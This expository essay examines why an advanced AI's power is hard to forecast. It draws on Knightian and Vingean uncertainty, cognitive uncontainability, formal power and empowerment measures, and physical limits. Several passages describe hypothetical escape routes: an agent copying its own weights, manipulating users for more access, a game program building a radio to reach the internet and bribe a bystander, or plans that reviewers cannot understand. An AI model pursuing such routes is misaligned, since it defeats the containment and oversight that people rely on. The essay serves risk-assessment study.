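# The limits of forecasting how much power an advanced AI could acquire

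## What is being forecast: capability, power and risk

Forecasting the power of an advanced AI means estimating, before the system has acted freely in the world, what it could do and what resources and influence it could gain as a result. Developers need this estimate to decide how securely to house a new system and whether to release it. Governments have begun to ask for it too. The European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 all call on developers to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that all three largely leave the method open. The code of practice that accompanies the European law calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and specialists do not agree on what they are.

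Forecasting how much power an advanced AI could acquire is hard partly because the estimate combines several quantities, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A score on a difficult exam is some evidence of what a system can do, but much weaker evidence of how much power it could acquire, and almost no evidence of how much harm to expect.

### Language models and agents

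Most of the systems in question have at their core a large language model, a program that has learned to process and produce language by training on very large amounts of text. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called "weights". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the model mostly predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and use rewards and penalties to make some outputs more likely than others.

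Developers do not write a language model's abilities into its program. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as "grown" from data and computing power, so that developers have no complete blueprint of the internal logic. An engineer can work out roughly what load a bridge will bear from the drawings, but a developer has to run a language model to find out what it can do.

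An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer, and to software ("scaffolding") that lets it plan, act, take in the result and plan again. A user sets the goal in ordinary language and the agent pursues it with little supervision. A chatbot that explains how to open a bank account and an agent that fills in the form may contain the same model, so the tools and scaffolding matter a good deal when estimating an AI's power.

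### Capability, power, disposition and risk

Suppose a burglar can open any domestic lock in his town within five minutes. That is his capability, and he has it whether or not he uses it. What he could gain from it depends on what people keep in their houses, whether he has a van, whether anyone will buy the goods, and whether any house holds something that leads to more, such as the keys to a warehouse. Whether he would steal is a separate matter, since the town's locksmith has the same skill and robs nobody. The insurer who covers the houses wants to know the expected loss, which depends on all of this. If one house in fifty is burgled each year and the average loss is £4,000, the expected loss is £80 per house per year.

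An AI system's capability is what it can do when given a task, tools and computing time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a more exact definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. Repeated success at a task is therefore good evidence of competence, but failure is weaker evidence that competence is missing, because the tester may have supplied a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

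Power is the resources and influence with which a system can bring about outcomes in the world. The nearest established term is "affordances", which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses for the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, such as internet access, permission to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues compare an agent that has access to cloud computing with a customer service chatbot. The agent has opportunities to create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights elsewhere, and the chatbot has none of these, however capable its underlying model is. People grant most of these affordances, but power also includes what a system acquires. The *Playbook* warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances, in which case it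 would have used a capability, persuasion, to gain power in the form of access.

Disposition is the tendency to use a capability or power in a particular way. Researchers usually call it "propensity", a word that implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an attempt to measure it with new benchmarks for four fairly harmless traits: a preference between red and blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. An example question on risk aversion offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, but a system that can calculate them may still take the $10. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in task performance.

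Choosing colours is very different from seizing resources, so the experiment supports the distinction but little else. It also points to a problem for testers. A system with strong communication skills but a weak tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at a persuasion task, and a tester who saw only the low score could wrongly conclude that the system lacked the ability. Further training or an instruction from someone else might then change the result. The dangerous disposition also doesn't have to be the system's own, since Bengio and colleagues note that a system could undermine human control because a person designed or instructed it to do so.

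Risk, finally, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Touzet and colleagues take this definition from an international safety standard, and set beside it the older formulation of Kaplan and Garrick, in which risk has three parts: a scenario, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequences. Write *p* for the likelihood of each scenario and *x* for the loss it would bring. If the scenarios do not overlap, the expected loss is the sum

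*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + …

taken over every scenario. Capability scores do not appear in this sum. They help an analyst to judge some of the likelihoods, and Touzet and colleagues accordingly treat them as inputs to a risk model. They complain that public attempts to estimate AI risk are largely limited to measuring capabilities, which leaves out such matters as who would misuse the system, against what target, and by which route harm would follow.

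### From training to safeguard

Capability, power and risk form a chain. Training produces capabilities, and tests measure some of them. A system's capabilities may allow it to gain power, in the form of resources and influence, through the access it starts with and any it obtains later. That power may lead to harm, depending on the disposition of the system or of the person directing it. An analyst uses all this to estimate the probability of harm, and a developer or regulator chooses a safeguard based on the estimate.

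Bengio and colleagues divide the problem of loss of control in much the same way. They use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would need sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The features of the environment that matter most are how critical the surrounding systems are (such as an energy grid or a payment network), what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do.

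Developers can observe some capabilities directly by setting a system tasks. Power is harder to observe, because there is no record of a system acquiring a resource until it has done so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that assessing the likelihood of harm also requires assessing a system's disposition, and that the science of evaluating both propensities and capabilities is at an early stage. It adds that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to model the whole route by which harm arises, but concede that analysts of the most advanced AI cannot specify and bound the ways it might fail, as nuclear and aerospace engineers can for their machines.

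AI developers have to put containment in place before a system runs. Containment means the technical and physical barriers that restrict what a system can reach or affect. Developers must decide how strong to make these barriers before seeing what the system does, just as the builder of a bank vault has to choose the thickness of the door before any thief has tried it. A common form of containment is the "sandbox", an environment that limits a system's internet access or its permissions to change files. Containment is needed even during testing, because testing what an agent can do to a computer network gives it an opportunity to do those things.

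The best evidence about a system's power would be a record of what it did when it was free to act, but that record begins only after the decision to release it. The *Singapore Consensus* observes that unexpected capabilities and propensities often come to light after developers have built and deployed a system. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

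Touzet and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed beforehand, before certifying a system for deployment. Many companies rely on a rougher method, the capability threshold, which is a level of capability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Both approaches require someone to commit to an estimate before the system has shown what it does when free to act.

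### Three kinds of ignorance

How good that estimate can be depends on what the analyst does not know. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know how the outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. (Safety engineers use the word more broadly, for any combination of likelihood and harm.) Burglary insurance roughly fits Knight's definition, because the insurer knows what can happen and how often.

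"Uncertainty", in Knight's sense, means that we can list the "alternative outcomes" but nobody can measure their probabilities. He explains that the situation is usually too nearly unique for anyone to group it with similar instances. The first release of a system more capable than any before it fits this description well, because there are no earlier releases of such systems from which to calculate frequencies.

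Knight conceded that a person facing a single case will still express an opinion as a probability, and feel towards it as towards any other probability. He thought that when only one case is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how people act. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King reject the conclusion some may draw from this, that an analyst can always supply a number. They find it tempting but misguided to believe that people attach subjective probabilities to all possible future events, and argue that this belief leads to "spurious precision".

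Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, distinguish between resolvable and radical uncertainty. A person can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or can describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel or an insurer's actuarial tables. Under radical uncertainty neither is possible, and Kay and King stress that people often do not know even the kinds of things that might happen. The publicity for their book gives the example that nobody in 2000 could have forecast how many smartphones shops would sell in 2020, because nobody knew what a smartphone was. A sales forecast made in 2000 would have left smartphones out altogether.

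Kay and King's term "radical uncertainty" overlaps with Knight's, because it covers more than cases where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. They count COVID-19 as a classic case, although experts had long expected pandemics and lacked only a probability for a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. In Knight's scheme, this is a case where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Forecasting is harder when the list of outcomes is itself incomplete, a condition Knight barely discussed. He added to his classification, "for completeness", events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement.

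In roulette, every term in the sum for expected loss is known. Under Knight's uncertainty, the scenarios are known, but the values of *p* are missing or are one person's opinion. When the list of scenarios is incomplete, the total leaves out the harm from the missing ones, however carefully the analyst has estimated the others.

All of these conditions can hold for the same AI system. A developer can run a model ten thousand times on one kind of programming task and count the failures. The same developer can list "the agent tries to obtain more computing power than its task requires" as a possibility but have no data on how often it happens. There may also be courses of action that nobody at the company has thought of, and this problem grows more serious as the system becomes better at planning than the people assessing it. In that situation, known as Vingean uncertainty, the assessors may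 predict the outcome better than the actions that lead to it.

### Two opposite errors

An analyst can go wrong by assuming a limit that does not exist. The most common way is probably to treat a system's failure on a test as proof that it lacks a capability, an inference the *Singapore Consensus* rules out for current tests. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts go further and dismiss catastrophic loss of control because they believe AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities. They may be right, but they need an argument that covers all future systems, and the shortcomings of present ones do not provide it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* assumes that a system's capabilities have some absolute limit. This is easy to accept, but the limit is reassuring only if someone can show that it lies below the level at which serious harm becomes possible.

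Forecasters can also assume unlimited power without argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to the inference from "more capable" to "more dangerous". They argue that a catastrophe requires a sequence of events: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, and recovery fails too. Each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, and exceptional performance on an intellectual task is not evidence for the whole sequence. The paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, but this point doesn't depend on them. Similarly, a burglar who can open every lock in town still needs time, transport and buyers, and must avoid being caught. Sienicki and Sienicki do not present their argument as reassurance, since blocking one route to harm leaves others open, and a system with little autonomy can do severe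 damage when used by someone who intends it.

The two errors have different practical consequences. A developer who assumes a limit that does not exist will build a barrier that is too weak, and will find this out when the system gets past it. If an analyst simply assumes unlimited power, the forecast is useless for choosing between barriers, because it implies that none would hold. No test result could count against that assumption either.

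## Why the options of a more capable planner cannot be listed in advance

An assessor who wants to know what an AI system could do usually begins by listing what it might try. Similarly, a prison governor might list the ways out (the gate, the roof, the laundry van) before deciding where to post guards. The list will miss any route the governor hasn't thought of. The governor should expect such gaps if an inmate is the better planner, because predicting everything that inmate might try would require planning as well as the inmate does.

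### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vingean uncertainty takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. An author cannot work out, step by step, the plans of a character who plans better than the author does.

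The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety written largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that if you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. They could still predict that it would tend to win, because they had written the criterion it used to choose its moves.

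Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which to expect, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer makes the same predictions for both programs on each turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that Deep Blue's opponent thought unlikely is probably a good one that the opponent missed, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

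A risk analyst who assigned probabilities to a system's next actions, and worked out the consequences from those alone, would rate Deep Blue and RandomBlue as equally strong. The belief that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing how it selects its moves, which a list of possible moves and their probabilities does not include.

The forecast of a win assumes a reasonably fair start, since a strong player who gives up enough pieces at the beginning will lose to a weaker one. It also assumes that the observer knows what the program is selecting for. Arbital argues that some prediction is possible even without this knowledge. If we found an alien machine containing superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. This forecast is much vaguer than "Deep Blue will checkmate you", and it would be of little help to someone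 deciding how to guard the machine.

### Options that nobody has thought of

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an agent with options that the people assessing it cannot all imagine or search. "Containing" an agent here means holding all its possibilities in one's head, not confining it to a sandbox. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but a program can also surprise people by searching strategies they find hard to think about, even if it is worse than they are at the task overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this second case. A surprising solution is therefore not much evidence that a program is generally more capable than its makers.

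In ordinary cases of uncontainability, people fail to think of a strategy but could see why it works once they were shown it. The strong form arises when the agent uses facts that the assessors lack. Yudkowsky's example is cooling a house in the 11th century. A householder of the time would understand bringing cool water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces. But the same householder, given only a sketch of an air conditioner, would not recognise it as a solution. To see why it works, they would need to know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, and that a compressor can help turn the vapour back into liquid somewhere else.

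Suppose a developer requires an agent to submit its plans for approval before acting. A reviewer can catch a harmful plan that is merely unexpected, just as a chess player can often see the point of a brilliant move once it has been played. But if the plan relies on facts the reviewer doesn't know, the reviewer may read the whole plan and see nothing wrong. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that assessors in such cases cannot readily set a low upper limit on how much the agent might achieve, and compares them to people in the 10th century trying to set a limit on 20th-century technology.

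Another entry, *strong uncontainability*, gives two general reasons to expect that we cannot list a more capable planner's options in advance. First, some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood. Second, earlier generations failed to foresee what later ones would do, even though they were the same species, so it would be odd if ours were the first to know all the relevant facts.

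The historical argument is weaker when applied to a single AI system. The inventors of the air conditioner could draw on centuries of other people's experiments, whereas a system that has only read what humans have written would have to discover any new facts by reasoning or running its own experiments. But strong uncontainability requires only that the assessors don't know the facts a plan relies on. A team of a dozen people doesn't know most of what is in a university library. A model trained on a good part of that library could produce a plan that nobody on the team would understand, even if a chemist elsewhere would.

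### From tic-tac-toe to the physical world

In tic-tac-toe, every option can be listed in advance. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every possible game, and a person can learn the few rules that guarantee a draw. Even the most intelligent player imaginable could do no better than draw against that person. *Strong uncontainability* concludes that an agent is only ever uncontainable in a particular domain, since any agent is containable in tic-tac-toe played on paper.

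Arbital's *rich domain* calls the opposite kind of domain "rich". A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and that its known rules do not let us easily prove that some event is impossible or some goal out of reach.

Chess under its formal rules meets the first condition, because no computer could go through every possible game. If each player had 20 legal moves at every turn, a game of 40 moves a side could go in more than 10¹⁰⁴ ways. Chess doesn't meet the second condition, because its rules still allow some absolute predictions. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however strong the player who moves it.

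The entry arranges domains on a spectrum that runs from formal tic-tac-toe, chess and Go to *real-world* tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after Go because it involves a physical opponent in a physical room. *real is rich* lists ways of winning a chess game that aren't in any rulebook, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching the pieces while they look away, or sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

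The legal moves in a computer game are not a complete list of what a program playing it could affect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a player called Alexei who observes a video game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. The rules of tic-tac-toe describe a program's situation in the same way, with nine squares as the only things it can affect. But the program runs on a machine that draws current, gives off heat and radio waves, and displays things to a person who may react to them. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe player that switches transistors to form a wireless radio, reaches the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. This scenario need not be likely to show that the program could have options outside the rules.

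Even in a rich domain, a planner's options are limited by what it can consider. A program that only compares board positions will never bribe anyone, even if it runs on the same computer as one that could. *Advanced agent properties* explains that, to come up with the radio trick, an agent would have to connect its own use of memory with a phone signal, the signal with phones, phones with the internet, and the internet with more computing power, and foresee that people might try to stop it. Yudkowsky compares narrow programs to a bee that can build a hive and a beaver that can build a dam, neither of which can learn from the other how to build a dam with a honeycomb structure. An engineer can list a narrow program's options by looking at what it searches over, but this method doesn't work for an agent that reads about radios, writes code and sends messages.

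How often real systems would fall into this class is a matter of judgement. *Real is rich* claims a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable. The claim covers any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a machine that reports only whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. The probability is a rule of caution, and nobody has measured the actual frequency.

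### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the argument about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

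If "the decisions" means all of them, refuting the supposition that a person can predict them shows only that there is at least one decision that the person cannot predict. It doesn't show that most decisions, or the important ones, are unpredictable. A beginner can predict Deep Blue's next move with certainty when only one legal move is available. The title of the journal version, as listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), appropriately limits the claim to the impossibility of accurately predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent.

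Being able to predict a planner's decisions does not necessarily make someone as smart as the planner. Deep Blue's programmers could have found out each of its moves by running a second copy on the same position, but this would not have made them better chess players. Someone who could work out each move by hand in a year would match the program's decisions but not its speed. The proof is convincing for a person who has to predict the decisions unaided, in advance and in the time available. It doesn't cover prediction with the help of other machines, although running a copy of a dangerous system to predict it would itself be risky.

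Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, much as they predict ordinary physical processes without following individual atoms. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable. Such a prediction would be about a class of actions, and it could be right even if nobody could name any action in that class.

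People may also be able to predict what a system will *not* do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using physical law to rule out possibilities, and an Arbital argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Such predictions require well-tested knowledge of the domain, but the assessor does not need to be as intelligent as the agent.

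Guaranteeing that a system is safe does not always require predicting its decisions, so Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability does not establish his conclusion that "100% safe AI" will forever be impossible. An engineer designing a lift, for example, cannot predict which buttons people will press, but can still guarantee that no sequence of buttons will open the doors between floors. However, the engineer has to know all the buttons and everything they are wired to, and someone assessing an AI system in a rich domain does not have the equivalent knowledge.

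Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, agree that safety does not require predicting a system's every output, only whether its behaviour will lead to outcomes in some acceptable set. They argue that this is not easy, because nobody writes the goals of a trained system into it, so observers cannot rely on knowing its goal as they could with Deep Blue. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers may believe that it has learned to solve labyrinths, until someone gives it red paint and it starts painting the floor. An observer can be confident that such a robot will achieve something but be badly wrong about what it will achieve.

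They also make a more ambitious argument, separate from the containment argument based on computability theory. They say that no intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before going through it. If a simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system would act safely, the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result early, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist. They admit that the first premise rests on intuition. It also concerns only certainty, and an assessor might accept a high probability. Some predictions about safety do not depend on what the system decides. If a computer has no means of sending a message, the system running on it cannot send one. The difficulty, again, is knowing that no such means exists.

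### Measuring power when every option is known

Researchers have defined an agent's power exactly, in several ways. These definitions are useful here partly because they make clear how much an assessor would need to know to apply them. They treat the world as a set of states, with a set of actions available in each state and a rule giving the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

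Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in it. V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted optimally for that reward function. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total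 into a weighted average reward per step.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors, one to a library and one to a workshop. At the next step it must go through one, and the door locks behind it for good. We give each of the three states an independent reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Once in the library, the robot receives the library's reward at every step. Its discounted future total, leaving out the present step, is that reward times γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back the reward itself. Each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and so averages 1/2, which means the library and the workshop each have a POWER of 1/2. In the corridor, the robot can still choose the better room. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.5 for the corridor, 0.3 for the library and 0.8 for the workshop, V\* is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing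 by 9 gives 0.8, the workshop's reward. Averaged over all reward functions, the larger of the two rooms' rewards is 2/3. The corridor therefore has a POWER of 2/3, which is 1/6 more than either room because the robot still has a choice.

Now suppose the corridor has a third door, behind a bookcase, which leads to a garage. The largest of three draws averages 3/4. An assessor who doesn't know about the door will calculate 2/3 without any arithmetic error, and nothing in the answer will show that a room is missing.

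Turner and colleagues discuss a similar case from the agent's side. They note that some policy would have the reader choose a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that depends on the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by one specific action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An agent exploring at random will soon find the other three and almost certainly never find those two. With the rewards used above, and counting only the long run, the agent's POWER is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it knows three end states and 5/6 when it knows all five. An assessor who knew of only three end states would be right about the POWER of an agent that knew the same three, but would underestimate that of a more capable agent that had worked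 out how to reach the other two.

The older measure is empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* as the capacity of a communication channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. It is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing the actions, where A is the action, S′ is the later sensor state, and I is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If each action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach.

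The robot in the corridor can reach two rooms, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Inside either room it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because its actions make no difference. The hidden door would raise the corridor's figure to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Salge and colleagues also describe an agent in a maze that can move in four directions or stay still. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but even with no walls these lead to only 61 squares, or just under 6 bits.

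Overlooking one action can completely change a measurement of an agent's influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one action has a different effect, empowerment rises to one bit. A tester who tried ten of the 100 actions at random would miss the different one nine times out of ten and report that the agent had no influence.

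The two measures can also rank agents' power differently. Empowerment does not depend on goals, so an agent that can switch each of a thousand lamps on or off has 1,000 bits of it, while an agent with one switch that shuts down a power station has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with another measure that, like POWER, is about achieving goals. In simulations of small random environments, the scores were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both measures only about half the time. Goal-based measures have a different weakness, since someone has to choose the goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal considered is to end up in an inescapable state, that state has the highest POWER.

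To calculate either measure for a real AI system, an assessor would need a full list of states and actions and the probabilities connecting them, which cannot be written in a rich domain. If every option on an incomplete list works as described, the list can still give a minimum for the agent's power, but not an upper limit. Both measures assume that the agent makes the best use of whatever options it has, so adding an option never lowers either one.

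Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an agent's empowerment over a number of steps cannot exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. An agent that may only answer ten yes-or-no questions therefore has at most 10 bits of empowerment, however intelligent it is. But those answers can have large effects if people act on them, and the 10-bit limit holds only if the agent has no other way of affecting anything. A similar assumption about the tic-tac-toe player's moves failed when it built a radio.

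## Upper limits from physics, computation and existing resources

An assessor may be able to set upper limits on what an AI system could achieve even without being able to list its options. A burglar, for example, can't steal more than the house contains, whatever his plan. Some of these limits come from physics and mathematics, and others come from the world's existing stock of computer chips.

### The energy cost of computing

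In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit of computer memory can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, the computer puts it into a fixed state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, normally as heat. At absolute temperature *T*, the minimum energy is

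*E* = *kT* ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules. Dividing this by Landauer's figure gives about 6 × 10³⁸ erasures, the most that any chips could perform with that electricity at room temperature, whether humans or machines designed them.

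For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimates that the largest known training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That run, for the model Grok 4, was already the largest known when the forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) opened in September 2025, so developers may well have done larger runs since without publishing the figures.

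The two numbers are in different units. An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication (a "FLOP"), and an erasure is the loss of one bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, converts between them. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8, and the note rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per operation, the electricity of 2025 would allow 6 × 10³⁷ operations, enough for more than a hundred billion training runs the size of Grok 4's.

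Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit is 3 × 10¹⁹, so chips could become roughly three million times more efficient before reaching it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". It also gives a figure of about 20 watts for the human brain's power consumption. At that rate, the electricity data centres used in 2025 could have run 2.8 billion brains for the whole year, and because brains exist, we know that physics permits that much thinking for that much energy.

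The limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that kept enough of a record to reconstruct every input from its output could in principle avoid it. The limit also doesn't directly constrain analogue machines, which compute with continuous quantities instead of bits. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that find an answer by settling into a state of low energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If such a network settles slowly enough, running it requires no minimum work. Writing each parameter still takes a few times *kT* of energy, but a trillion parameters would take only about 10⁻⁸ joules in total. A real machine would have to work faster, which would take more energy. The same is true of an ordinary computer, because *kT* ln 2 is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit infinitely slowly.

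Forethought also estimates the total room for growth, leaving aside human constraints such as regulation. It measures this in "effective compute", which counts better software as though it were extra computing power. Better chips could multiply effective compute by about 10⁶ before reaching Landauer's limit. Making more chips could multiply it by another 10⁵ using solar energy captured on Earth, or by 10¹⁴ using all the energy the Sun emits. Better software could add a factor of about 10¹². Using only solar energy captured on Earth, the combined increase would be about 10²³.

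The estimate for software gains is large, but it depends little on physics. Forethought compared the 10²⁴ operations that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ it expected GPT-6 to need, which is 100,000 times as many. It then multiplied this gap by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, for ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain, and took the middle of the range. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations instead would shrink the first gap from 100,000 to 500, so the estimate depends too heavily on the choice of model to be much of a limit. Nor does it help a developer decide whether to connect an agent to the internet to know that the agent's successors might have 10²³ times the effective compute.

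### How far ahead anyone can predict

Greater intelligence helps an agent partly by letting it foresee the results of its actions. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so nobody can foresee very much. Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts. A ball rolls without friction among three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated by gaps *L* of 5 cm. The player launches the ball and wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

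Suppose the ball is off course by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is round, the ball meets a part of the surface that faces in a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, so the actual path and the intended one separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*dL*/*R*. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce, and after *N* bounces

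*d*ₙ ≥ 5ᴺ × *d*₀

where *d*₀ is the error at the start and *d*ₙ the error after those bounces. If *d*₀ is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the error is about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have struck the next disk in the centre might miss it altogether.

More thought would not help, because the rules of the game are already known exactly and the geometry is easy. More precise equipment would help only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only about eight more. Heninger notes that quantum mechanics prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely than that would make its velocity less certain, and the prediction would fail after a similar number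 of bounces.

Weather is similar. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on historical averages for the place and season. A far more intelligent forecaster with better instruments might add some days, but it could not predict in March whether it would rain on a given afternoon in August.

Chaos limits an agent that can watch what happens and act again much less than it limits a plan fixed in advance. Heninger explains that professional pinball players do much better than beginners because they catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at ramps that reliably return it, so it spends little time where its motion is chaotic. An agent can also keep correcting errors. If the player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error at the next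 disk would be about half a millimetre for a fairly direct hit, however long the game went on. Cutting off the agent's view or its ability to act would restore the limit.

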